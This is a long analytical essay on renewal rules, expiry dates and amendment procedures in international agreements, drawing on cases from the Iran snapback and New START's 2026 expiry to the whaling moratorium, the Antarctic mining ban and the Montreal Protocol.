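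Iran was already exceeding the limits when the first two expiry dates passed. In August 2020 the United States asked the Security Council to extend the arms embargo, but only one other member voted in favour, and the embargo lapsed that October. The missile restrictions lapsed in 2023, although European governments kept similar sanctions of their own.

The October 2025 date had a stronger effect because some parties were about to lose the right to bring back the old sanctions on Iran. Any participant in the deal could report a serious violation to the Security Council, and the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning.

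By the summer of 2025, little of the deal was left. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States bombed three of them nine days later. Inspectors estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the attacks began. Britain, France and Germany then offered to postpone the October deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for this uranium and resumed talks with the United States. When they saw too little progress, they started the thirty-day procedure on 28 August, early enough for it to finish before the deadline.

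The sanctions returned on 28 September, three weeks before the right to restore them would have expired. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move and declared on 18 October that Resolution 2231 had ended as planned. The three European governments held that the restored sanctions, which have no expiry date, were in force.

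## Renewal rules and what happens when nobody acts

The sanctions on Iran returned in 2025 because negotiators had agreed ten years earlier that deadlock in the Security Council would bring them back. Any commitment with an end date needs a default, a rule for what happens if the parties do not agree. The default often decides the outcome, because governments quarrel over terms or run out of time.

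### Who can block what

Many fixed-term agreements continue only if all the parties consent, so any party can block renewal. Under a permanent agreement, any party can instead block changes, because the rules stay the same unless all the parties consent to change them. Governments choosing between the two are therefore choosing between the risk of losing a good rule and the risk of keeping a bad one.

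The choice also affects which state can demand concessions. Suppose an arms limit is worth 10 a year to one state and 2 to its rival, and both get nothing if it lapses. When the limit comes up for renewal, the rival can demand something in return for its consent. If they split the total of 12 evenly, the first state has to give up 4 a year, in a form such as trade concessions. If the limit were permanent, the rival couldn't demand this. But suppose the limit becomes outdated, and a better version would be worth 13 to the first state and 1 to the rival. If the old limit is permanent, the rival can refuse the new one until the first state compensates it for its loss.

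Unanimous renewal becomes harder as membership grows. If each party independently has a 99 percent chance of agreeing, two parties will renew 98 percent of the time. For the 166 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), the chance is

0.99¹⁶⁶ ≈ 0.19.

Real governments do not decide independently, and a lone holdout comes under heavy pressure, so the true odds are better than this. But the others have to apply that pressure again at every renewal.

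The UN Security Council has imposed both sanctions that continue until it votes to end them and sanctions that expire unless it votes to renew them. In August 1990 it imposed sanctions on Iraq with no end date. Lifting them required a new resolution, which the United States or Britain could veto, and most of them lasted until 2003, although France and Russia had turned against them years earlier. The legal scholar David Caron called this problem the "reverse veto" in 1993. When the Council imposed an arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea in May 2000, it set a twelve-month limit. The two countries made peace that December, and the embargo lapsed the following May without a vote.

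### Other renewal rules

Unanimous renewal is only one option. The parties can make renewal automatic, let a majority decide, or permit a single extension.

| Renewal rule | If nobody acts | Who can end the commitment when a term runs out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent of all | It ends | Any party | The WTO's moratorium on digital customs duties |
| Automatic | It continues | Each party, for itself, by giving notice | The Genocide Convention |
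| Majority vote | It depends on the text | A majority | The Non-Proliferation Treaty's decision in 1995 |
| One permitted extension | It ends | Any party the first time; the second time it ends anyway | New START |

Automatic renewal can make a temporary treaty almost the same as a permanent one. The Genocide Convention took effect in January 1951 for an initial ten years. After that period, it has renewed automatically every five years for each party that has not given notice of withdrawal at least six months before. The latest renewal, in January 2026, drew little attention. The main difference from a permanent treaty with a withdrawal clause is that parties can leave only at set times, so the others have some certainty between those dates.

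A state that wants to leave such a treaty must take a visible step. In 1950 the Soviet Union and China signed an alliance that would last thirty years and then renew for five years at a time unless one of them gave a year's notice. By 1969 their troops were fighting each other on the border, but the alliance, though empty in substance, stayed legally in force until 1980, when it expired because China had given notice the year before.

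Majority renewal prevents a single state from blocking renewal, except in a two-state treaty, where a majority requires both states. However, a state may be bound for another term against its will, which could discourage some governments from signing. A majority can also do little about a state that is essential to the agreement and has a right to withdraw.

Permitting one extension is a compromise between flexibility and pressure to negotiate a new treaty. A parliament can approve the extension when it approves the original treaty, so the government can extend quickly later. After the extension, the parties need a new treaty to keep the limits legally binding. This is supposed to make them negotiate, but it works only if they want a successor.

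### How New START ended

New START took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years, with the option of one extension of up to five years. It limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed launchers (missiles and bombers). It also capped each country's deployed and reserve launchers at a combined 800, to make it harder for either side to expand quickly.

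The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts that in the last months of 2020 Donald Trump offered a short extension of the treaty if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads. Russia refused. Joe Biden took office sixteen days before the treaty was due to expire and agreed with Vladimir Putin to extend it for the full five years. Biden did not need another Senate vote because senators had approved the option to extend along with the treaty.

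Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In early 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty, and made its return conditional on the United States ending its support for Ukraine. Russia stopped exchanging data and notifications, and the United States responded in kind. The treaty's limits mostly held. The State Department judged that Russia had not gone far above them, though it may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

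On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits, without verification, for a year after the treaty expired. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Russian foreign ministry confirmed on 4 February 2026 that it had received no formal reply. The treaty expired the next day. For the first time since 1972, the United States and Russia had no treaty limiting their long-range arsenals, either in force or waiting to take effect.

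Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". American officials objected that New START left out Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, and that China was expanding its arsenal without limits. China refused to join disarmament talks while its forces remained much smaller.

For a while it was unclear whether the two sides had reached an informal deal. Their representatives had reportedly discussed a six-month understanding in Abu Dhabi. But according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), Christopher Yeaw, a senior American arms control official, said on 17 February, "I know of no such agreement". A few days earlier, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, had told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

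Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks. Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial by an advocate of disarmament, points out that the three countries had made the same declaration about nuclear war in 2022 and had belonged to a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. Nine months after New START expired, there were still no negotiations on a successor.

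### What the end date cost

Political disputes had already weakened the treaty considerably by February 2026. Neither country had inspected the other's forces for nearly six years, and they had exchanged no treaty data for about three. The end date did not cause either loss, and it did not stop the two governments from negotiating a replacement during the fifteen years they had to do so.

An earlier lapse did little harm, largely because both governments were working on the next agreement. START expired on 5 December 2009, and New START took effect fourteen months later. In between, the only binding limits on the parties' long-range forces came from a looser 2002 treaty. Both parties said they would keep to the spirit of START while they finished its replacement, and neither began a build-up.

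New START's end date removed its legal limits, along with the obligations Russia could have resumed by ending its suspension. It also made leaving easier. Trump only had to leave a letter unanswered, whereas if the treaty had been permanent, its withdrawal clause would have required him to give three months' notice and state his reasons, much as Bush had to do with the ABM Treaty.

A notice period might have delayed the end of New START without preventing it. Trump had already withdrawn the United States from two arms control treaties of unlimited duration, on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and on observation flights in 2020. American complaints about China would also have applied to a permanent treaty.

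The most serious consequence may be still to come. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. It could also raise the number on its land-based missiles from 400 to as many as 800, though part of that increase would take years. Crews could load bombers fastest, within days or weeks. Russia could add roughly 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. If both countries added as many warheads as they could, their deployed arsenals could nearly double.

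The Federation thinks a full expansion is very unlikely. Both countries planned their new missiles and submarines on the assumption that the limits would continue, and changing those plans would take money and staff that the United States, at least, does not have to spare. They therefore have some time to negotiate, but they must now judge each other's forces mostly from satellites and other intelligence.

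### The balloon ban of 1899

A commitment can also outlast its purpose because nobody acts. At the first Hague Peace Conference in 1899, delegates initially supported a permanent ban on dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons. Captain William Crozier, an American delegate, persuaded them to limit the ban to five years with what was in effect an argument from option value. He argued that the balloons of the time were too inaccurate to be of much use, but that nobody had any experience of the weapons they were proposing to ban forever. A craft that its crew could steer, he said, might one day save lives by deciding battles quickly.

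The ban had lapsed by the time the second conference met in 1907. By then several armies were experimenting with airships, and the Wright brothers had flown. The delegates renewed the ban until the close of a third peace conference, which they expected in about 1915. The First World War broke out before then and the third conference never took place, so the declaration is still formally in force.

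The renewed ban restrained nobody in 1914 because it applied only to wars between its parties and stopped applying as soon as a non-party joined the fighting. Britain and the United States had accepted the renewal, but Germany, France and Russia had not. On 6 August 1914 a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège. Belgium was a party, but the ban did not apply because Germany was not.

The lapse still made a difference, because Germany, France and Russia had accepted the original five-year ban and could drop out when it expired by not signing again. If the ban had been permanent, they would have had to denounce it openly to leave. Even a permanent ban would probably have failed, though, because Britain had refused to sign in 1899, and its entry into the war on 4 August would have released everyone from the ban two days before the attack on Liège.

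The 1907 delegates had avoided another gap by tying the end of the ban to an event instead of a date, but they did not say what would happen if the event never took place. This oversight was harmless because the ban was already useless. A restriction that mattered could, with the same omission, bind its parties for decades with no agreed occasion to reconsider it.

### The pause in whaling

The International Whaling Commission, the body through which governments regulate whaling, voted in July 1982 to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 seasons. The decision passed by 25 votes to 7, one more than the required three-quarters of votes cast. Because scientists disagreed about how many whales were left, the decision also required the Commission to assess its effects by 1990 and consider other limits.

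The zero limits had no expiry date. Replacing them required the same three-quarters majority as adopting them, so just over a quarter of the voting members could keep them in place.

The scientists did much of what the Commission had asked, assessing several stocks and developing a cautious method for calculating how many whales hunters could take. The chair of the scientific committee resigned in 1993 in protest at the Commission's failure to adopt the method. The Commission endorsed it the following year but has never used it to set a catch, officially because members could not agree on rules for inspection. In 2018 Japan proposed allowing some commercial whaling again. The proposal needed 51 votes but received 27, with 41 against. Japan left the Commission the next year and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Norway had resumed commercial whaling in 1993, which it could do because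 it had formally objected to the 1982 decision and was never bound by it.

Better information did not settle the dispute because the reasons for the ban had changed. In 1982 the main question was how many whales there were. As the answer became clearer, at least for minke whales, many governments argued that commercial whaling was wrong however many there were, and a minority of the votes was enough to keep the ban in place. This was probably good for whales, since a moratorium that expired in 1990 would have needed a new three-quarters majority to continue. But a government that accepts a pause until the science improves should check how many votes it will take to end the pause.

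### Twenty-eight years of renewals at the WTO

In May 1998 WTO members declared that they would continue their practice of not charging customs duties on electronic transmissions. This commitment was political, so no member could bring a case if another broke it. It was also temporary, and members had to renew it by consensus, usually at their ministerial conferences, which take place about every two years.

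The moratorium was easy to renew in its early years, even after it lapsed. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) describes lapses in 1999 and 2003, when conferences in Seattle and Cancún collapsed over other matters. Members renewed the moratorium in 2001, with retrospective effect, and again in August 2004. Members expected it to return, and none imposed duties in the meantime. Jose thinks the practical difficulty of taxing data probably discouraged duties more than the moratorium did.

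The promise had cost governments little in 1998, when companies sold few products digitally. As digital trade grew, several developing countries came to see it as costing them tariff revenue and limiting their freedom to shape their own industries. Because renewal required consensus, members could also withhold their agreement to gain concessions in unrelated negotiations. In 2022 India, Indonesia, South Africa and others threatened to block renewal, and the members agreed to it only in the last days of the conference. For the first time they set an explicit end date, so that the promise would expire on 31 March 2024 unless they decided to extend it. In 2024 they set a new end date of no later than 31 March 2026 and did not mention extension.

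The United States and its partners began the March 2026 WTO conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, by asking for a permanent moratorium on e-commerce tariffs. India and South Africa had wanted the moratorium to expire. Both sides softened, and the main dispute became how long to extend it. Brazil and Türkiye wanted two more years, as in the past. The United States wanted to extend it until the end of 2030, with a review after four years, and argued that businesses needed predictability. The members could not agree, so the moratorium lapsed. The conference's chair said that they "ran out of time", according to Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026). Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial* explains that members had linked the moratorium to talks on WTO reform, which also remained unresolved.

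The governments in the final dispute all asked for an extension, but they didn't agree on one. Fearon's model may explain why they fought over its length. A two-year term would soon have given Brazil another chance to bargain, while the American proposal would have delayed that until about 2030. The governments may also have feared the deadline less because the earlier lapses, in 1999 and 2003, had little effect.

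This time the members have been slower to restore it. Türkiye announced in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension, but Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the council met in October without reaching a decision. Meanwhile, 67 members have agreed on interim steps to apply a separate agreement on electronic commerce, which includes a ban on these duties that they expect to be permanent. Another 23 had promised by May not to charge each other the duties. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that the United States criticised the head of the WTO for accepting the formal deposit of the e-commerce agreement, while the European Union defended her right to do so.

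The lapse therefore replaced a weak promise among all members with stronger promises within smaller groups. Companies that trade within those groups may be better protected than before, but members outside them are now free to impose duties.

### Does forced renewal produce real review?

The WTO's experience is discouraging for supporters of sunset clauses, who say that an expiry date makes governments re-examine a rule. WTO members set up a work programme on electronic commerce in 1998 and promised in 2022 to study the moratorium's scope more intensively. But when the moratorium expired, they had still not settled whether it covered only the data that carry a film, for example, or also the value of the film itself.

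American national security law offers more evidence, because Congress has put expiry dates on some powers and not on others. Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues that an expiry date changes what happens when legislators avoid a difficult subject. To take back a permanent power, Congress usually has to override the president's veto with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A power with an expiry date lapses unless both chambers vote to renew it, so a majority in either can end it or insist on changes. Ending debate in the Senate normally takes sixty votes, so forty-one senators can also block a renewal.

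Lauenroth's examples of permanent powers are the 2001 law that authorised military force after the September 11 attacks and the 2002 law that authorised it against Iraq. Presidents have invoked the 2001 law nearly forty times, in countries from Niger to Yemen, and used it to fight groups that Congress did not have in mind. In 2021 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 161 to repeal the Iraq law, but the Senate did not vote on the bill, and the law stayed in force until Congress repealed it in December 2025. If the law had been due to expire in 2021 unless Congress renewed it, the House's opposition and the Senate's inaction would have ended it.

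Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a contrasting example. It lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Congress passed it in 2008 with an expiry date and has renewed it several times. The 2012 renewal made no major changes. The January 2018 renewal added privacy protections for Americans, and the April 2024 renewal added more, including audits of the FBI's searches and a requirement that a supervisor or lawyer approve them. Both bills passed with slightly less than two-thirds in at least one chamber, so a presidential veto could probably have blocked the same protections in a separate bill. Before the 2024 vote, the government declassified an unusually large number of documents to argue for renewal.

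This suggests that renewal can produce real changes, but not through the expiry date alone, since revelations about misuse and errors came before both sets of reforms. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* describes a similar case, the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, and Congress replaced it two years later, when the law behind it was expiring. In both cases, the expiry date meant legislators had to listen to critics who already had evidence. Without such evidence, as in 2012, renewal was close to a formality.

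Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Berman argues that expiry dates on counterterrorism laws have not led to meaningful reassessment, partly because the crisis atmosphere does not fade as legislators expect and partly because presidents dominate this area of policy. Worse, the dates help such laws pass, because a legislator with doubts about a sweeping power may vote for it on the belief that it is temporary, when in practice it remains in force.

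Lauenroth replies that Congress overreacts to attacks with or without an expiry date, and cites the permanent law of 2001. That law shows that legislators can overreach without a sunset clause, but it doesn't rule out that a sunset clause sometimes makes overreach easier. Koremenos's model gives some reason to think it does, since a short term is attractive because it gets hesitant parties to sign. Berman was also writing before the reforms of 2018 and 2024, which are the best evidence on the other side.

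An unrelated dispute can decide a renewal, as has since happened with Section 702. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reports that Democrats refused to extend it in June 2026 because they objected to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies. It lapsed on 12 June. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relied on information collected under it.

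Collection continued after Section 702 lapsed. A court authorises it for a year at a time, and each authorisation remains valid until it expires, even if the law has lapsed (McDaniel, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, 2026). The court had last approved it in March. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies asked Congress to restore the law, but by the middle of the month legislators had not decided whether to include it in the annual defence bill (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). The court's authorisation has prevented a sudden loss of intelligence, but it has also made it easier for Congress to put off a decision.

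Treaty negotiators can borrow the overlap by keeping limits in force for a year after a failed renewal, so that one unanswered letter or a late conference would not end them. They should be more careful about borrowing the case for expiry dates. Section 702 gives a government a power, which it loses if Congress fails to act and then has to justify getting back. Because an arms treaty restricts its parties, their failure to act would lift the restrictions and leave whoever wants restraint to justify it. A treaty would need expiry dates on its exemptions and permissions, but not on its limits, to put the burden where Lauenroth wants it.

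## Permanent treaties that can be revised

States can also set treaty limits with no end date and revise the details as they learn more. They have done this for Antarctica, outer space and the ozone layer. The results vary widely, partly because the treaties differ in what members can change, how many must agree, and whether a change binds members that oppose it.

### Territorial claims in Antarctica

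By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims, but each reserved the right to make its own. These nine countries signed the Antarctic Treaty with Belgium, Japan and South Africa on 1 December 1959, and it took effect in June 1961.

*The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1961) allows only peaceful uses of the continent and bans nuclear explosions there. Article IV leaves territorial claims as they stood in 1959. No party gives up its claim or accepts anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, no party may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing a party does can strengthen or weaken a claim.

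This last rule would help even if the treaty ended. States that expect an arms limit to expire often start building up before it does, as the naval powers did in the 1930s. But a research station built while the Antarctic Treaty was in force would not strengthen its owner's legal claim afterwards. Governments still choose station sites partly to show their presence, so the rule has reduced the incentive to build up early but has not removed it.

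The Antarctic Treaty's consultative parties are the twelve original members and later members that do substantial research in Antarctica. They meet regularly and can add rules without amending the treaty. A measure takes effect once all of them have approved it. They can also amend the treaty at any time, but only unanimously.

Since June 1991, thirty years after the Antarctic Treaty took effect, any consultative party has been able to call a review conference. The conference could adopt an amendment by majority vote, but every consultative party would have to ratify it. If any had not ratified it within two years, any party to the treaty could withdraw by giving two years' notice. The treaty contains no general right to withdraw.

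No government has called a conference to review the Antarctic Treaty, and none has left it. Argentina and Britain stayed in the treaty even while they fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982.

The need for unanimity has made some additions very slow. A related commission, which regulates fishing in the Southern Ocean, also decides by consensus. In 2016 it created a large marine reserve in the Ross Sea, but only for 35 years, as a compromise with members that resisted a longer term. Those members probably would not have agreed to a permanent reserve. Heath (2026) reports in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* that in 2026 the commission failed for the tenth year in a row to create another reserve, when its members could not agree to protect the western Antarctic Peninsula.

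### From a mining treaty to a mining ban

The 1959 Antarctic Treaty had no rules on minerals. In 1977 the consultative parties agreed not to explore for minerals while they negotiated rules. In June 1988 they adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. Anderson reported in *Antarctic Treaty Talks Break Down As Scientists Debate Impact Of Mining* that the convention had taken eight years to negotiate and seemed certain to pass until several countries abandoned it.

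Two accidents in early 1989 helped turn public opinion against the Antarctic mining convention. An Argentine supply ship ran aground and leaked fuel off the Antarctic Peninsula, and the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska. That May, Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that his government would not sign. The convention could not take effect without every country that claimed territory in Antarctica, so Australia's refusal was enough to stop it. In August, France joined Australia in calling for a ban on mining.

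The consultative parties then negotiated the Madrid Protocol, an environmental supplement to the Antarctic Treaty, in just under a year. They adopted it on 4 October 1991. It took effect on 14 January 1998, after all 26 countries that were consultative parties in 1991 had ratified it. Article 7 bans any activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research.

The parties reversed their policy in a little over three years without changing the 1959 treaty. It helped that no country had ratified the minerals convention and no company was mining. Mine owners and the governments that taxed them would have resisted a ban much harder.

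### What changes in 2048

In 2048, fifty years after the Madrid Protocol took effect, the procedure for amending it changes, but the mining ban does not expire. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* calls the "50-year ban" a common misconception that arises from the protocol's review clause. Article 25 sets out the amendment procedure (Centre for International Law, *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, 2019).

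Until then, the ban can change only if all the consultative parties agree. From January 2048, any of them can call a review conference, where lifting the ban would take three steps:

1. A majority of the protocol's parties would have to adopt the amendment, including at least three-quarters of the 1991 consultative parties, which means 20 of the 26.
2. The amendment would have to include a binding set of rules for deciding whether, and on what conditions, mining is acceptable.
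3. Three-quarters of the consultative parties at that time would have to ratify it, including all 26 from 1991.

Under the third step, each of the 26 keeps its veto. There were 29 consultative parties in 2024, so if the membership stayed the same, only three countries (Bulgaria, Ukraine and Czechia) would lose theirs.

The second step resembles a relaxation condition, because the ban continues unless a stated event occurs. But that event is an agreement on mining, so the parties would still face a difficult negotiation.

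A more serious weakness is that any party could leave the protocol, with two years' notice, if an amendment adopted at a review conference had not taken effect within three years. The United States had insisted on a way out before it would sign. No party could leave before 2053, and then only if 20 of the 26 had already agreed on rules for mining. A single discontented government could not create this opportunity alone, but a large group could pressure the rest by threatening to leave.

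Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* warns for this reason that the ban is "not immune to pressure". The parties have so far reaffirmed the ban. Tracey's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* describes a 2016 resolution in which they declared their firm commitment to keep it. They adopted another in Helsinki in 2023, which three-quarters of the consultative parties sponsored, according to an American statement quoted by Daily Maverick (2024). *The Antarctic Treaty*, by the conservation coalition ASOC, argues that the difficulty of reaching consensus also makes a major change unlikely. However, the resolutions are not binding, and governments adopted them when mining in Antarctica was not profitable.

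The parties can change the protocol's technical annexes more easily. An amendment to the annex on environmental assessment normally takes effect a year after the meeting that adopted it, unless a consultative party objects or asks for more time. By contrast, a newer annex on liability for environmental emergencies, completed in 2005, needs formal acceptance by every country that was a consultative party at that time, and it has still not taken effect. The procedure is probably not the only reason, since this annex could make governments and tour operators pay for accidents.

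### The Outer Space Treaty and its missing rule

The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967 and took effect that October. The United Nations (2002) published it with the four later space treaties. Article II bars countries from acquiring the Moon or any other part of space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. Article IV bans nuclear weapons in orbit and reserves the Moon for peaceful purposes.

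The Outer Space Treaty has no end date, but it is easy to leave. Article XVI lets a party withdraw on one year's notice without giving a reason, whereas the ABM Treaty required a party to cite extraordinary events. No party has left the Outer Space Treaty, which had 116 parties at the start of 2024, according to a Secure World Foundation paper (2025).

Changing the treaty is harder. Under Article XV, any party may propose an amendment, which takes effect once a majority accepts it but binds only the countries that accept it. A majority could therefore adopt new rules while the leading space power kept the old ones. The treaty also has no review conference where parties could raise outdated terms, and they have never amended it.

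The treaty's biggest gap is that it prevents a country from owning the Moon but has no rule on who owns ice or metal dug out of it. Some lawyers argue that mining for profit is a banned form of appropriation. Others compare it with fishing on the high seas, where no country owns the water but a crew may keep its catch. Article I supports the second view by allowing every country to use space freely, though it also requires that use to benefit all countries.

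Some countries have adopted the fishing view in national law. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens the right to own and sell resources they extract in space, while stating that it claimed no territory there. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan passed similar laws over the next six years.

The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries signed in October 2020, spread this interpretation further. Their signatories affirm that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. On 31 August 2026, Türkiye became the 71st country to sign (NASA, 2026).

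The Artemis Accords only partly fill the gap. They are a political commitment, and SpacePolicyOnline's *Latvia and Jordan Join Artemis Accords* (2026) notes that they apply to governments' civil activities and not to companies or national security. Under the general law of treaties, later practice can settle what a treaty means if it shows that the parties agree. That agreement is hard to establish when two major space powers, China and Russia, have not signed the Accords.

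Still, a company planning a mine will look first to its own country's law. When the parties to a permanent treaty don't update it, the countries that act first can strongly influence its meaning.

### Did anyone have much to lose in 1967?

The Outer Space Treaty is often explained by how little governments had to lose at the time, and this is partly true. No one had set foot on the Moon, and mining it was far beyond anyone's ability. Nuclear weapons in orbit would also have been less accurate and harder to control than missiles on the ground.

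The treaty's omissions support this explanation. It allows spy satellites, which both superpowers relied on, and long-range missiles, which pass through space on the way to their targets. The Soviet Union was testing a weapon that would enter orbit and come down before completing a full orbit, and the United States accepted that these tests did not break the treaty.

But the two governments had something at stake. In 1966 NASA received more than 4 percent of federal spending, largely to reach the Moon before the Soviets. President Lyndon Johnson proposed a treaty that May, when neither side could be sure of getting there first. Each gave up the chance to claim territory in return for the other doing the same.

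This fits the insurance argument that Forethought makes about sharing the gains from AI. In its example, two powers have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with only 1. If each cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets, the gamble is worth no more to it than a guaranteed

√(10,000 × 1) = 100 units.

An equal split would give each 5,000. Even a power with a 90 percent chance of winning would prefer the split, so such a deal is possible even when the race is not close.

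Forethought assumes in its numbers that the loser ends up with almost nothing, which was not true of the race to the Moon. Its numbers also show that the two explanations for the treaty conflict, because insurance is valuable when a lot is at stake, while the usual account depends on little being at stake. Each explanation probably applies to a different part of the treaty. The superpowers gave up orbital weapons because they had little use for them, and gave up territorial claims partly because each feared the other's claims.

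Low stakes alone were not enough to secure agreement. When governments next attempted a treaty on the Moon, in 1979, nobody could mine there either, but most still refused to join.

### Why so few states joined the Moon Agreement

The Moon Agreement opened for signature in December 1979 and took effect in July 1984, after five countries had ratified it. It repeats the ban on national appropriation and declares the Moon and its resources the "common heritage of mankind". It also covers every other body in the solar system except the Earth.

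Article 11(5) leaves the rules for mining to a later international regime, which the parties must set up "as such exploitation is about to become feasible". The regime must aim to share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that helped explore the Moon. Until then, the parties may collect samples and use lunar materials to support scientific missions.

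Article 18 of the agreement also put the question of revising it on the General Assembly's agenda ten years after it took effect. After five years, a third of the parties could request a review conference if a majority agreed. The conference would have to consider the mining rules. In 1994 the General Assembly considered revision and decided to do nothing for the time being.

Most countries had not joined by then, and the agreement still has fewer than twenty parties. France and India signed but never ratified it, and the United States, Russia and China never signed. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon* shows that Venezuela joined as late as 2016, but Saudi Arabia left in January 2024 after signing the Artemis Accords.

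American negotiators had helped write the Moon Agreement, but no president has sent it to the Senate for approval. Campaigners for space settlement lobbied the Senate against it in 1980. They feared that nobody would be able to mine until an international body had set the terms, and that developing countries would use their numbers to demand a large share. Supporters replied that the text contained no moratorium on mining and gave weight to the countries that did the exploring. Neither side could prove its case because countries had not yet negotiated the terms.

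This uncertainty created a hold-up problem. A company would have to spend heavily to make mining feasible, and its success would start the negotiations over how much it could keep. Countries with space programmes had little reason to accept that risk when they could stay out and perhaps join later, once they knew the terms. Developing countries also gained little by joining, since any benefits would have to come from space powers that had not joined.

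The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea also treated the deep seabed as common heritage, but it contained detailed rules for mining it, and the leading industrial countries rejected those too. Many joined only after a 1994 agreement made the rules much friendlier to mining companies. This suggests that the main obstacle was the sharing principle rather than deferral. Deferral made it worse, because nobody could say how much the principle would cost.

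The Moon Agreement's timing was also poor, because it postpones the bargaining until mining is about to become feasible. By then, the mutual uncertainty that helped in 1967 will have largely gone. Governments will have a good idea of who can mine, and the likely winners will have less reason to share. The Antarctic consultative parties, by contrast, negotiated their minerals convention before anyone had found a deposit worth mining.

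The agreement also does not assign any institution to decide when mining is "about to become feasible", so a government that prefers to wait can always argue that the time has not come.

### How the ozone treaties kept up

A layer of ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. Governments disagreed about how serious the danger was. In the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, they promised research and cooperation but accepted no binding cuts. Finke points out that they left the choice of restrictions to later protocols.

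This deferral lasted only two years. In May 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, shortly before research flights produced strong evidence that CFCs were the cause. The protocol required developed countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. It also froze the use of halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

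The original cuts were too small to protect the ozone layer, but the parties had a quick way to tighten them, called an adjustment:

1. Expert panels review the science, the environmental effects and the available substitutes at least every four years.
2. A party proposes a stricter limit on a chemical that the protocol already covers.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, which under the current rules must include majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting.
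4. The new limit binds every party six months after formal notice, with no need for national ratification.

A party cannot opt out of an adjustment the way Norway opted out of the pause in whaling. A party that finds the new limit intolerable has to leave the protocol, which no country has done. It can leave on a year's notice once it has been bound by the controls for four years.

Adding a chemical or a new kind of duty requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties used both procedures in London in June 1990. An adjustment set 2000 as the date for ending the original CFCs in developed countries, and it took effect for all parties about eight months later, in March 1991. An amendment added further chemicals and a fund to help developing countries, and it took effect after 25 months, in August 1992, for the countries that had ratified it by then. In November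 1992 another adjustment moved the CFC deadline from 2000 to 1996.

The parties have since ended almost all production of the chemicals the protocol was first meant to control. In 2022 scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. In 2018 researchers exposed cheating when they reported new emissions of a banned CFC, much of it from eastern China. The emissions fell sharply after that.

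### Why adjustment worked for ozone

The adjustment procedure let governments act on new evidence without waiting for every parliament to vote again. It was acceptable because its scope was narrow. When a country ratified the protocol, it knew which chemicals were covered and that the limits on them would probably tighten.

But the procedure alone cannot explain the success, because the parties have made every adjustment by consensus and never had to overrule a reluctant government with a two-thirds vote. The possibility of such a vote may have encouraged opponents to compromise, but they also had several other reasons to agree.

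Substitutes for CFCs were cheaper and easier to find than many companies had predicted. A few firms made most of the CFCs, and some could profit from selling the substitutes. Stricter limits created a market for their research, which is the opposite of the hold-up problem in Harstad's models.

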